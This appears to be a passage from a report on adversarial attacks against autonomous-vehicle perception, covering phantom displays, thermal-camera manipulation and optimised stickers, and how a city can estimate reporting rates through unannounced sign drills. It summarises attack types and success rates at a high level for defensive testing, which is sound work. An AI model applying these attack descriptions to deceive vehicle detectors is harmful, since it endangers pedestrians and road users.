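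Some security specialists argue that real attackers don't bother with optimised inputs, because simpler methods work. The gaming cases and some experiments support this view. Attackers who use traffic cones or false bookings don't need to search for a pattern. Gupta and Passerone describe phantom attacks, in which an electronic display shows a fake pedestrian or speed limit, making the vehicle brake or speed up. Aaryan and Zhou describe an attack on thermal cameras that uses the camera's own image processing to exaggerate or suppress heat. In real-world tests, it made detectors miss up to 100% of pedestrians and created false obstacles with 91% success. Optimised stickers, by contrast, failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack and production car.

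But cones and cancelled bookings are the easiest attacks to notice. A successful hiding attack may look like an ordinary missed sign, and someone who copies a model has good reason to keep quiet. The claim is also a weak guide to future attacks, because once one person has designed a pattern, others can print it. It fairly describes the documented cases and is a good reason to test simple attacks first, but not to leave out optimised ones.

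The more likely each attack is to be reported, the more strongly an absence of reports suggests that few or no attacks have occurred. If each attack has probability r of being reported, the chance that N independent attacks produce no report is (1 − r)^N. That chance falls below 5% after almost 300 attacks if r = 1%, but after only five if r = 50%.

The city can estimate r for altered signs by running drills. Testers put up altered signs without telling the monitoring staff, and every shuttle that passes has a safety driver on board. If the staff find and report all ten signs in ten drills, the 95% lower bound on r is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. At that rate, three real attacks would have less than a 2% chance of all going unreported, so a year without reports would be good evidence that there were no more than two. The result applies only to attacks that resemble the drills, so the testers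 should include the most effective patterns they have found and put some of them on quiet roads and temporary signs.
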